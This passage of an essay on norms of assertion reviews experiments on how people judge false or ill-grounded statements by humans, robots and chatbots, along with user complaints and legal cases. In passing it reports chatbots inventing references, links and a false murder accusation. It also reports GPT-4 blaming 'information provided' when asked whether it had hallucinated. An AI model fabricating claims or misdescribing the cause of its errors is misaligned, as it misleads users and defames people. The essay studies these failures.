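|---|---|---|
| Maria should not repeat the inventory's mistake (Turri) | Truth, knowledge | Belief, justified belief |
| June may give the right time from a stopped clock (Kneer) | Truth, belief, justified belief | Knowledge |
| June and Bob may say something false on good grounds (Kneer) | Belief, justified belief | Truth, knowledge |
| Carlos may not state his hunch (Kneer) | Justified belief, knowledge | Belief |
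| Maria may not deny having the watch, though she is right (Reuter and Brössel) | Justified belief, knowledge | Truth, belief |

The justified-belief norm fits every row except the first, so much depends on why Turri's participants answered as they did.

### What "should" means

Reuter and Brössel also reran the inventory story with just over 200 people, replacing the inventory with an electronic database. The database is wrong in every version, so Maria's statement is always false. They varied the question and whether the story mentions that Maria knows the database is imperfect. The table gives the share of participants who answered yes.

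| Question | Story mentions that the database is imperfect | Story leaves this out |
|---|---|---|
| Should Maria tell her guest that she has the watch? | 18.5% | 62.5% |
| Was Maria permitted to tell her guest? | 76.9% | 87.8% |

The top left figure reproduces Turri's finding, and changing one word of the question reverses it. Reuter and Brössel explain this by an ambiguity in "should", which can express either an obligation or what would serve a person's aims. They compare a well-known psychological test in which someone puts an object in one container and leaves, and a second person moves it to another. When the first person returns, in one sense she should not look in the original container, because the object is not there, but looking there would break no rule. Similarly, Maria wants to give her guest the right answer, and telling him that she has the watch would not achieve this.

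Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, tested the explanation by repeating Turri's first experiment and asking participants what they had meant by saying that Maria should not make the statement. Most had meant that making it would not serve her aims. Marsili and Wiegmann then changed the materials, partly by altering the tenses, so that most people took the question to be about what a norm requires. With these materials, participants' judgments overwhelmingly favored the non-factive norms.

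The first of Turri's two replies is that his 2017 study allowed for practical considerations, and falsehood still predicted participants' answers. But participants did not rate whether the statement would serve Maria's aim of answering correctly. If they took "should" to mean that, falsehood would be the best predictor, as he found. The study shows that "should" was not a matter of morals or manners, but it cannot show that the word expressed a rule.

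His second reply, *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, is more successful. He tested 210 people on his original text, with and without the sentence about the imperfect inventory, and removing the sentence made no difference. Overall, 18.8% said that Maria should make the false statement and 92.7% that she should make the true one. He points out that Reuter and Brössel had made other changes without acknowledging them. For example, their participants judge Maria after she has already answered, and their version without the sentence states that the database was malfunctioning "unbeknownst to Maria".

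The first of these changes may explain a good deal. In Turri's version, Maria has not yet spoken, and participants know that the watch is not there. When asked what she should say, they are in effect advising her with information she lacks. Once she has spoken, it is too late for advice, so participants naturally judge whether she did anything wrong.

But wording cannot be the whole explanation, because Kneer asked what Bob "should" say and still found that between 65% and 83% of participants approved of the false statement, compared with less than 20% for Maria. Another possible reason is that Maria could perhaps have looked for the watch, whereas Bob could hardly inspect Jill's car while his wife waited for an answer. One of Reuter and Brössel's participants wrote that Maria could not be sure "without checking her collection". An experiment that varied only how easily the speaker could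 check would test this explanation.

### Hindsight

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken argues that Turri's results are an example of outcome bias, the common tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. Turri's ratings give this some support. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the irrationality of Maria's statement 1.47 when the inventory was right and 3.58 when it was wrong, although she had consulted the same reliable inventory in the same way. If a bad outcome can make a reasonable statement seem less rational, it can also make it seem like something she should not have said.

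Hindsight may affect judgments of justification too. In a second experiment in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, 399 people judged whether Maria's evidence justified her in thinking, or in saying, that she had the watch.

| Judgment | Inventory right | Inventory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence justifies her in thinking it | 100% | 70.8% |
| Evidence justifies her in saying it | 98.0% | 40.4% |
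| Evidence "actually does" justify her in saying it, instead of "only seems to" | 83.3% | 10.0% |

Turri concludes that, by ordinary standards, whether an assertion is justified depends on whether it is true. If he is right, evidence for a justified-belief norm does not count against a factive one, because participants who require justification may also be requiring truth. The bottom row supports his conclusion least, because the words "only seems to" encourage readers who know that the inventory is wrong to report that it misled Maria. The row above is stronger evidence, since the options were plain and most people still denied that her evidence justified her assertion. In Kneer's three-country study, by contrast, the vast majority considered Bob's false belief justified, so here too the answer varies with the story.

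Participants can also make the opposite mistake and judge the situation only from the speaker's perspective. Up to 24% of those who judged June said that she knew the time when the clock was wrong, which is impossible if knowledge requires truth. They may have meant that she would have said she knew. People who answer this way will approve of any statement that seems right to the speaker, which makes the results look less factive than they should. In *Revisiting Norms of Assertion* (2018), Turri claims to have found a critical confound in the experiments that challenge the knowledge norm, and reports a new study that supports the norm. He later cites this paper among those that test the effect of taking the speaker's perspective.

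### Judging the statement or the speaker

Participants tend to focus on truth when asked about a statement, and on the speaker's grounds when asked about the speaker. The clearest example is the word "correct". In a 2015 study, Turri and Peter Blouw asked whether a false assertion was correct, and Kneer and Marsili observe that participants could have taken this to mean "true". Turri's ratings of irrationality were also about what Maria's "statement will be", so some participants may have been rating the sentence rather than her conduct.

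Studies of reputation measure what listeners think of the speaker afterwards, so they don't rely on how participants understand "should", "permitted" or "justified". Kneer and Marsili report two experiments by Mélinda Pozzi and Diana Mazzarella on people who speak with confidence. Speakers who were wrong but had good evidence did not lose standing, while speakers who were right but had poor evidence lost some credibility. This supports the justified-belief norm.

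### Truth as success

Kneer and Marsili combine Marsili's view that assertion aims at truth with a norm that requires good grounds. On their account, an assertion succeeds if it is true, and the speaker may make it if they have good grounds for it.

A norm that requires speakers to have good grounds for what they say could promote truth, since speakers can control how carefully they check but not whether their sources contain a misprint. Traffic rules are similarly meant to prevent accidents, and they reduce them by requiring things drivers can control, such as keeping to a speed limit, rather than by forbidding accidents themselves.

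This proposal accounts for both sets of results. Participants who take "should" to be about aims reject Maria's false statement because it would miss the aim, while participants who consider what is permitted accept it. The proposal also explains why listeners can object to a statement for being false without blaming the person who made it. Turri once defended a similar view, on which good assertions express knowledge and permissible ones need only reasonable belief, but he later held that permissible assertions also require knowledge.

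The proposal implies that if a false statement has failed without breaking a rule, withdrawing it is appropriate but not compulsory. Kneer and Marsili's review of experiments on retraction is consistent with this, but those experiments mostly concern claims such as "Fish sticks are tasty", which a speaker may come to reject because her tastes have changed. People might be stricter if the claim were about the time of a train.

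It is easy to construct an account that fits two conflicting sets of results after the fact, so the support for this one comes mainly from Marsili and Wiegmann, who predicted how participants would read the question and then tested that prediction. Their finding does not settle whether assertion aims at truth or at knowledge, because Maria's false statement misses both aims. Graham holds that the best assertions express knowledge.

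### Breaking a rule without blame

Defenders of the factive norms can excuse June as they excuse the clerk with the misprinted timetable. On this view, participants who called her false statement permitted may have meant only that she was not to blame for it.

There is evidence that people confuse being blameless with breaking no rule. Turri and Blouw found that when a person blamelessly broke a rule, roughly half of participants (49% to 56%) denied that the person had broken it. People might therefore approve of a false statement partly because they are reluctant to accuse the speaker.

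To refute this defense, an experiment has to produce a result that would be unlikely if participants were only excusing the speaker. Kneer and Marsili, who have both run experiments that favor a non-factive norm, offer four such results.

In several studies, between 75% and 91% of participants approved of false but well-grounded statements, well above the half that Turri and Blouw found. The difference is suggestive but not decisive, because different stories could produce different rates of excuse.

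The second is that many participants said not only that the speaker may make the false statement but that she *should*. People who excuse a broken promise do not usually recommend breaking it. But under Benton's secondary norm, speakers should keep quiet when they judge that they do not know, and June has no reason to think she does not know. A participant who imagined being in her place could therefore accept the knowledge norm and still recommend that she speak.

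The third comes from Kneer's yogurt experiment, which also asked whether Julie "could be reproached" for what she said. If participants were confusing permission with freedom from blame, the reproach ratings should explain why they approved of her statement more in some versions than in others. But in a statistical analysis, only the justification ratings significantly explained those differences.

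The fourth finding is the strongest. Turri and Blouw's participants stopped denying that a rule had been broken once they could answer that the person had broken it unintentionally. Marsili and Wiegmann similarly let their participants answer that the speaker had violated the norm inadvertently. If people approve of false statements only because they excuse the speaker, many should have chosen this answer. Almost nobody did, and the vast majority said that the speaker had not violated any norm.

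A defender of the knowledge norm could still answer that people are poor judges of the rules they follow, as fluent speakers often are of grammar. This would protect the norm from Marsili and Wiegmann's result, but it would also remove the support from Turri's experiments, which rely on the same kind of judgment.

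## Experiments on how people judge AI speakers

Researchers could test which norm people apply to chatbots by repeating the experiments on human speakers with a chatbot as the speaker. For example, June's stopped clock could be replaced by a chatbot's outdated timetable, and participants could say whether the chatbot was permitted to give the time. Markus Kneer, who ran the June experiment, leads NIHAI (Norms in language-based Human-AI Interaction), a project with researchers in Austria, Switzerland, Poland and Romania that plans to compare chatbots with human speakers. In August 2026, the *NIHAI* page of HERA, the European research network that supports the project, still listed the comparison of assertion norms as in preparation, along with a study of how training on human feedback relates to those norms.

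For now, the evidence comes from experiments designed to test other things, such as whether people think a robot can lie or how much they trust a chatbot after it makes a mistake.

### What the NIHAI researchers have published

In one of the project's first four papers, Kneer and Viehoff (2025) report that people judge AI systems and humans by different moral standards. When fairness conflicted with overall benefit, participants were more likely to say that an AI system should choose the fair option than that a human should. People who expect different moral choices from an AI may also expect it to follow different rules when it speaks, so the results for human speakers may not apply to AI speakers.

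According to HERA, Kürthy and Kneer found that people were more likely to call a story fake news if its content was false or if it was deceptive about its source, and that deception about the source could matter even when the content was true. Their paper does not concern statements by AI, but it treats falsehood and deception as separate faults, as a test of assertion norms must.

The University of Graz's *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)* describes plans to compare languages and cultures and to test whether people's judgments depend on the AI's role, the model's complexity, the stakes and how much of a mind people see in the AI. The project runs until 2028, according to the University of Zurich's *Norms of Assertion in Linguistic Human-AI Interaction*.

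### The robot receptionist

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested whether people judge a lying robot as they would a lying human. The story used in the experiment is about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel, who is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager, Mary. Ken thinks she is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he says, "The manager is currently not in the hotel." In some versions Mary is in her office, as Ken thinks, and in others she has gone out without his knowledge, which makes his statement true.

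Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States and kept 333 after exclusions. Each read one of the four versions, then said whether Ken had lied, whether he had intended to deceive the guest and whether he had actually deceived him. The percentages for lying come from the paper, and those for intention and deception were calculated from its regression coefficients.

| Judgment | Human, false | Robot, false | Human, true | Robot, true |
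|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive the guest | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Ken actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved, from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot). The robot received about as much blame as the human. Both received less when the statement happened to be true, even though Ken had done the same thing for the same reason. This looks like the hindsight effect that may explain some of the results for human speakers.

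People were 19 percentage points less likely to say that the robot intended to deceive when its statement was true than when it was false. The gap for lying was smaller and could be due to chance. Exclusions may also have affected the comparison, because Kneer removed anyone who misjudged whether Ken's statement was true or false, leaving 143 people in the true versions and 190 in the false ones. If the groups started at about the same size, he must have removed many more people from the true versions, probably because some people called the statement false when Ken only thought it was.

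The robot Ken said something that it believed to be false but that happened to be true. Its statement satisfies only the truth norm, like that of the railway clerk who gives the right time while trying to mislead. Most people still called Ken's statement a lie, so they were willing to fault a robot for violating the belief norm even when what it said was true.

This does not refute the truth norm, because its defenders can say that lying is a moral wrong, separate from the fault that a norm of assertion describes. Kneer asked about lying and blame, but not whether Ken should have made the statement or was permitted to. The experiment also cannot decide between the belief, justified-belief and knowledge norms, because in every version Ken believes that his statement is false, which breaks all three. Kneer measured the intention to deceive but did not vary it.

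Participants were also told that Ken "thinks" Mary is in her office, whereas real users have to decide for themselves whether a machine has beliefs. Kneer cites earlier experiments in which he and Michael Stuart found that people attributed knowledge to AI systems about as often as to humans when the story had a moral element. Most people declined the option of putting "knowledge" in quotation marks to show that they meant it loosely. People were much less willing to say that an AI painter wanted to make a painting or believed it was making one. If people's willingness to attribute beliefs depends so much on the subject, they may apply the belief norm to a robot that hides its manager but not to a chatbot that gets a date wrong.

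*Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) describes a study in which people gave their opinions of three deceptive robots. They accepted a lie about the outside world that spared someone pain, but not a robot's lie about its own capabilities. Both lies break the belief norm, so something else must explain the difference, such as kindness or the importance of knowing what a machine can do.

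Researchers also use "deceptive" more broadly than Kneer does. *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems*, which combines a survey of 220 people with 12 interviews, applies the word to any false, inaccurate or misleading output from ChatGPT. A sincere mistake then counts as deceptive, so a complaint about "deception" in this sense could be based on any of the four norms.

### Wrong times and invented references

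A chatbot can be wrong because it misread good information or because it made something up. Both errors violate the truth norm, but making something up more clearly violates the justified-belief norm. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbot apologies, included both kinds of error.

The 162 participants read short chats between a chatbot and a user named Alice. In one, the chatbot gives her the wrong time for a reservation, apparently because it confused time zones. In another, she asks for research on mindfulness and it cites an article that does not exist. In a third, she says she likes solving problems and working in teams, and it suggests nursing or teaching. Alice asks whether it would have said the same to a boy. The chatbot then apologizes and gives a better answer.

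Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that they would be angry and would stop using the chatbot. The average was 3.69 for the invented article, 3.43 for the wrong time and 3.27 for the career advice, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But participants said they would trust the chatbot to answer correctly next time significantly more after the wrong time than after either other mistake.

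Their comments showed a similar difference.

| Comment | After the wrong time | After the invented article |
|---|---|---|
| Trust would depend on how the chatbot did in future | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| Loss of trust | 9.2% | 17.5% |
| Would change how they use the chatbot | 8.7% | 15.5% |
| The user may have caused the error | 11.8% | 4.1% |

One participant would not be angry about the invented article "because it's one mistake", but would probably stop using the chatbot because it might happen again. This response concerns the chatbot's reliability more than the false statement. A chatbot that invents one reference may invent others, whereas confusing time zones suggests a narrower problem.

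These results fit a norm that requires good grounds, since both statements were false and people lost more trust when the chatbot had nothing to base its statement on. But the two chats differ in other ways. An invented article could embarrass a researcher, while Alice could correct the time from memory. Some participants also thought she might have caused the confusion herself. The career advice doesn't help separate the norms, because the chatbot only says that nursing or teaching "might be great options", which is hardly false.

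A better test would keep the mindfulness question and add a version in which the chatbot invents a reference that happens to match a real article. The truth norm permits this citation, but the justified-belief and knowledge norms forbid it. If people lost as much trust in this chatbot as in the one that cited a nonexistent article, the falsity of the citation could not explain the loss.

Apologies did not clearly repair the damage. Participants generally preferred an apology that explained the error to a bare "I'm sorry" or one that expressed sympathy, but for the invented article none of these preferences was statistically reliable. In that case, the chatbot explained that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. This in effect admits that it had poor grounds for the citation and might have poor grounds for its next answer too.

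### The same advice from a chatbot and a scientist

Researchers in Germany came closer to testing how people judge a true statement with doubtful grounds. In October 2023, they asked 508 adults to imagine a friend who wanted advice on sunscreen containing nanoparticles. The participants then read a chat in which a chatbot called ChatAI answered questions on the subject, giving only correct information. About half the participants saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality.

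The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's general attitude toward chatbots was much more strongly associated with their ratings.

This may suggest that people do not mind if a chatbot lacks good grounds as long as its answers seem right, but 55% of the participants failed a question about whether they had been told about the data sources. Excluding them did not change the result, though it left a much smaller sample. The researchers also suspect that the warning was too general. Readers cannot tell from "This system may be unreliable" which answers to check, as they could from "I could not find a study on this."

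A chatbot's wording can affect how people judge its answers. Most people in Asad and colleagues' experiment favored the deceptive answer with higher commitment. They might still blame the chatbot for sounding so sure once they learned it was wrong.

In February 2024, the German researchers gave the same information to 1,059 other adults and attributed it either to ChatAI or to a human scientist. On a seven-point scale, the scientist scored 5.64 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11. The information scored 5.38 for credibility when attributed to the scientist and 4.96 when attributed to the chatbot. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people often think of machines as free from personal bias. But participants rated the scientist as more objective, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in credibility and most of the gap in trustworthiness.

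The information was identical, so its truth cannot explain the gaps. People may have assumed that a scientist has better grounds, which would fit the justified-belief norm. Or they may have thought a scientist was more likely to be right, since few of them could have checked the claims about nanoparticles. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to tell participants afterwards whether the advice was correct and then ask whether the speaker should have given it.

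### Who takes the blame

Kneer's participants could blame only Ken, not Mary, the hotel or the company that built the robot. Equal blame for the robot and the human therefore does not show how people would divide blame if they could also blame the others.

Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants how far chatbots control and are responsible for their own actions, and the average rating was 2.53 out of 7. About 39% of the comments described a chatbot as programmed code that cannot act, and 30% as a machine without consciousness. Another 31% pointed to the people involved, including users as well as developers. One participant wrote, "The humans behind the AI are responsible," and some thought that users should check what a chatbot tells them.

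Kneer, Loi and Christen found in *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction* that participants considered human agents more responsible for harm than AI agents, but blamed the supervisors of AI agents more than the supervisors of humans. Some philosophers worry about "responsibility gaps", in which an AI causes harm and nobody is responsible for it. Kneer and colleagues conclude that ordinary people do not perceive such gaps, since they assign some of the blame to the supervisor. The researchers think a "retribution gap" is possible, in which people want to punish someone but find nobody suitable. They also found that about half of the participants trusted an AI and a human equally when the two had the same abilities, though this varied a great deal between individuals.

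This finding seems to conflict with one that Kneer cites in his paper on lying. He worried that if people blame robots, they might put too little blame on the humans who use them for deceptive advertising or political smears, and he reports that his experiments with Stuart found this effect. The two results may be compatible, because a supervisor who fails to prevent an error is in a different position from a person who uses a robot to spread a lie. In the second case, the robot can share the blame as an accomplice.

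Developers may deserve blame regardless of what the public thinks. In a 2026 paper for the NIHAI project, Voinea and colleagues argue that companies can be responsible when the use of a chatbot contributes to harm, because they keep meaningful control over it after release. This fits Freiman and Miller's proposal that a machine's makers can answer for its "quasi-testimony". Ashktorab and colleagues use the same idea to explain how a chatbot without beliefs or intentions can apologize.

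In one version, after suggesting nursing or teaching to Alice, the chatbot apologized and explained that its assumption reflected stereotypes in its training data. Some participants took this explanation as an excuse that shifted the blame. Across all three chats, 12% of those who rejected an explanatory apology gave this kind of reason. People who say in general that a chatbot cannot be responsible may still expect it to take responsibility for a mistake.

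Because people can divide blame between a chatbot and its developer, a low blame rating for the chatbot does not by itself show that they reject the knowledge norm. A person might think that a chatbot should not have invented a reference, but blame its developer because the chatbot is only a program. Experiments on chatbots therefore need to ask separately whether the statement was proper and who, if anyone, is at fault.

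### Whether the designs can separate the norms

To separate the four norms, an experiment has to vary truth, belief and grounds independently and include statements that are true but poorly grounded. None of these designs does all of this.

| Experiment | Truth | Belief | Grounds | True but ungrounded statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot receptionist (Kneer) | Varied | Always disbelieved | Always against the statement | Yes, but the speaker also disbelieves it |
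| Chatbot mistakes (Ashktorab and colleagues) | The time and the article are both false | Not described | Differ, along with the subject | No |
| Sunscreen advice with or without a disclaimer | Always true | Not described | Doubtful in one version | Partly, since the sources are only unknown |
| Sunscreen advice from a chatbot or a scientist | Always true | Not described | Differ only through the choice of speaker | No |

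The railway clerk's five situations would work for a chatbot with a few changes. A traveller asks a station's chatbot when the last train leaves, and it answers "23:10". The chat window can show participants whether it looked at the current timetable, last year's or none at all. The story then reveals whether the time was right. If people object to a lucky guess as much as to a wrong one, that would count against the truth norm. Their reactions to an answer that came from an old timetable but happens to be right would distinguish the justified-belief norm from the knowledge norm.

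Belief is harder to show. Kneer could write that Ken thinks Mary is in her office, but many of the participants in the apology study would probably object to "the chatbot thinks that the train leaves at 22:50". An experimenter could instead show the chatbot's written reasoning, in which it works out that the train leaves at 22:50 before telling the traveller 23:10. The question would also need careful wording, because Turri and his critics disagree over "should" and "permitted".

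### Written stories and live chats

All the experiments above that compared people's reactions to different AI statements used written stories or ready-made chats. *Vignettes or Bots* (Schuetzler, Wells and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects the results by having some participants read about a chatbot and others talk to one. The researchers varied cues meant to make the chatbot seem human, including a human name and a typing indicator. The cues made the chatbot seem significantly more human to participants who read about it but had no detectable effect on those who talked to it.

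This finding is directly relevant to two of the experiments. Kneer's robot is called Ken, and in a written story a human name is one of the few things a reader knows about the speaker. The name may have helped make people's judgments of the robot so similar to their judgments of the man. In the second sunscreen experiment, participants who watched the chat unfold with typing indicators rated the source as more objective and more trustworthy than those who saw all the text at once, whether the source was the chatbot or the scientist. People who were typing their own questions might not have noticed the indicators.

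Schuetzler and colleagues measured only how human the chatbot seemed, so they did not show that judgments of truth, trust or blame change in live conversation. Some plausibly do. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, note earlier evidence linking seeing a system as human with trusting it. They also distinguish attributing emotions or consciousness to a model from attributing intelligence to it, so a cue that makes a chatbot seem warmer may not make it seem better informed.

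Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, had 254 Americans talk to a chatbot to find out whether it gave problematic or unfair answers. These live conversations are closer to ordinary use than reading about Alice, but when people choose their own questions, the researcher cannot ensure that one group gets a true answer with poor grounds and another a false answer with good ones. Telling people to look for problems also makes them more suspicious than most users.

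*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) took the opposite approach to studying reactions to AI refusals, using answers that an AI had generated beforehand. Participants were first told that the study was about judging the accuracy of AI text, and learned its real purpose only later, so that they would not pay special attention to the refusals. A live test of the norms could combine the two methods. Participants would type their own questions about a journey, and the software would insert a prepared answer when they asked about the last train.

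## What users complain about in real conversations and cases

People also judge AI statements outside experiments, when they correct a chatbot, leave an angry review or go to court. They had a use for the answer, and no researcher chose the wording of their criticism. If users hold chatbots to a norm of assertion, they should complain about the fault that the norm forbids.

### The complaint each norm predicts

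| Norm | Predicted complaint | What else the words could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | "That is wrong." | A correction that blames nobody |
| Belief | "You lied to me." | "You told me something false", whatever the chatbot believed |
| Justified belief | "What did you base that on?" | A request for a source from someone who accepts the answer |
| Knowledge | "You made that up." | "That is false", or "You deceived me" |
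| Knowledge | "Why didn't you say you weren't sure?" | "You had poor grounds", which also fits the justified-belief norm |

The complaint "That is wrong" fits both the truth norm and the knowledge norm, since both forbid every false statement. The user may also be describing the sentence without accusing the speaker.

"You made that up" is the most ambiguous complaint, because a user who says it could be appealing to any of the four norms. The question about not being sure is clearer, because a user who cared only about truth would object to the error and not to the confidence. "You were right, but you had no way of knowing" would best separate the knowledge norm from the truth norm, but people seldom have occasion to say it.

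### Twenty-four arguments with ChatGPT

In a master's thesis at Radboud University, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) studied how users respond to chatbot errors they recognize. Erdal selected conversations from a version of WildChat that contains 990,372 exchanges between users and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024.

1. Filters kept English conversations with at least three messages from the user, no computer code and little toxic language. This left 97,729.
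2. A program searched for user messages that began with words such as "no" or "actually", or that had a word such as "wrong" or "incorrect" in the first sentence. Reading the matches yielded four conversations in which the user pointed out an error and then pursued it further. Erdal found a fifth by browsing.
3. In these five, the chatbot usually apologized after a correction. A second program therefore looked for two apologies in a row, and reading 161 matching sequences yielded 19 more conversations.

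Erdal analyzed six of the 24 in detail and described four ways in which users hold the chatbot to account.

| What the user does | Example | Nearest norm |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the chatbot | "that is incorrect", followed by what a court case was really about | Truth |
| Asks for something the user already has, as a test | Requests the text of a passage after looking it up | Truth or knowledge |
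| Suggests an explanation and asks the chatbot to confirm it | "did you hallucinate?" | Justified belief or knowledge |
| Suggests an explanation and asks the chatbot to confirm it | "Are these fake websites you made?" | Belief |
| Complains directly | "Dick move dude" | Belief |
| Complains directly | "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister" | None, since it concerns usefulness |

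In one conversation that touches on several norms, a user asked GPT-4 to describe the asteroid Perdix, and it gave the catalogue number 11195. The user replied, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?", which is the complaint we would expect under the truth norm. GPT-4 agreed and apologized.

The user went on to ask why GPT-4 had said 11195 and whether it had hallucinated. GPT-4 denied this and blamed "an error in the information provided". The user insisted that hallucination was a well-known problem with AI, then asked where GPT-4 had found the incorrect information. These questions are about the chatbot's grounds, not only whether its answer was true, as the justified-belief and knowledge norms predict. The user never accused it of lying, so nothing in the exchange points to the belief norm.

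The exchange is still weak evidence for the knowledge norm. The user asked about grounds only after noticing a false number, and might have been curious about the cause without thinking that GPT-4 had broken a rule. GPT-4 also prompted the question about the source by mentioning "information provided" without saying who provided it.

A chatbot's replies can shape a complaint even more strongly. The user who wrote "Dick move dude" had asked GPT-3.5 how to get around the restrictions on an iPad, and it supplied several links that did not work. When the user asked whether it had made up the websites, it said it had and apologized for misleading them. The user then complained about its conduct. But the confession is no evidence that the model had believed the links were fake, because, as Erdal points out, a language model tends to produce whatever reply suits an accusation. The user's opening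 message had also told the model to make up answers when it did not know them.

The user who complained about having a robot had asked for a link to a laptop's support page and received three dead ones. Earlier in the conversation, when GPT-3.5 said it had no access to the laptop's manual and so could not read it, the user answered "Got it". That fits Benton's observation that "I don't know" fully excuses a speaker from answering. The user lost patience when GPT-3.5 confidently gave links that failed, though three dead links also wasted more time than one refusal.

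These conversations cannot show how common each kind of complaint is. Erdal chose the six because they were interesting to analyze, and one of the search programs looked for words such as "wrong" and "false", which favors complaints worded in the truth norm's terms. The search through apologies avoids that bias, but it finds only errors that users noticed and pursued.

### App reviews and forum posts

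Larger studies report what share of complaints falls into each category, but the categories match the norms of assertion only loosely. For *My AI is Lying to Me* (2025), Massenon, Gambo and colleagues collected three million reviews of 90 AI apps. Keyword filters reduced these to about 350,000 reviews that mentioned AI, and then to about 20,000 that might describe a hallucination. An algorithm ranked the 20,000, and two researchers read 1,000 of them. They confirmed 350 reports of hallucination and sorted them by type.

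| What the user reported | Share of 350 | Example | Nearest norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | 38% | A travel guide calls Paris the capital of England | Truth |
| Nonsense or irrelevant output | 25% | A request for a science-fiction plot produces a list of farm animals | None |
| Invented information | 15% | A recipe app invents a spice called "solar-salt" | Knowledge, though truth fits too |
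| Four other types, such as contradictions and malformed images | 22% | An avatar has three hands | Mostly none |

Complaints about wrong facts outnumber complaints about invention by more than two to one. Similarly, "wrong" appears 150 times in the 350 reports and "made up" 70 times. But a claim about an invented spice is also false, so the two categories do not correspond to separate norms. One of the coded examples of invented information is a picture of a dog with five legs, which is not an assertion.

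Despite the paper's title, the coding scheme has no category for lying. The search phrases do include "bot is lying", in a group about confusion and distrust, but the phrases the researchers list include nothing like "it should have said it wasn't sure". The search could easily have missed a review that objected only to overconfidence, and no category would have fit it.

Massenon and colleagues estimate that 1.75% of the reviews flagged for AI errors describe hallucinations, and *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) repeats the figure. This figure, the paper's best known, is a minimum, because the researchers found 350 real reports in the 1,000 reviews they read but divided by all 20,000 flagged reviews. The paper also gives its algorithm a precision of 65%, although only 35% of the reviews that the researchers read were real reports. It finds that these reviews averaged 1.8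 stars, but that is partly because the algorithm favored low ratings.

Reddit users describe a wider range of problems. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) gathered 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model extracted each reported risk and assigned it to one of seven categories from a US government framework. It matched human labels on 87% of 200 test items. Of 32,302 links between a chatbot and a reported risk, 18,863 (58%) fell under "valid and reliable", which covers inconsistent performance as well as wrong facts.

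One user compared using GPT to throwing something into the trash from far away, because it sometimes works and sometimes fails. That complaint is about reliability over many answers, and even someone who had received mostly true answers could make it. It is closer to the knowledge norm than a correction of a single date, but the study's main categories do not separate the two. Only 1.23% of reported risks concerned whether users could understand how a chatbot reached its output. This is weak evidence that few people care whether a chatbot has good grounds for its answers, because opaque reasoning and poor grounds are different faults. Li and colleagues also suggest that people mostly report what is immediately apparent in daily use.

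### Complaints to regulators and courts

A formal complaint has to name a standard, because a regulator or judge must decide whether someone broke it. The defendant is a company, so the regulator or judge doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot can deserve blame.

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with Austria's data protection authority in April 2024. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and OpenAI had said that it could not correct the date. The complaint relies on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires personal data to be accurate and companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. This accuracy requirement is close to the truth norm. But noyb also objected that ChatGPT kept giving wrong dates instead of telling users that it lacked the information, and that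 objection matches the knowledge norm.

In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of a man who ChatGPT said had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The story was false but included his real home town and the correct number of children. noyb argued that a general warning about mistakes does not excuse a company for spreading falsehoods. It asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output. By then, the Austrian authority had passed the earlier complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which said that month it was still handling it.

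Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. A page on the airline's website said that he could not. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

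The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show both that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading and that Air Canada had been careless. The claim would have failed if Air Canada had taken proper care, or if the chatbot had happened to describe the policy correctly.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the falsehood was much worse, but the plaintiff lost. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The journalist checked the claim and did not publish it, but Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025, a Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial. The judge held that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered damages. She also held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's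 position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and the signs that it was unreliable on this point.

That last finding implies that ChatGPT did not assert the accusation, if asserting something means presenting it as true. noyb's reply to such reasoning is persuasive when every answer carries the same warning, because such a warning, like the disclaimer in the sunscreen experiment, does not show readers which answers to doubt.

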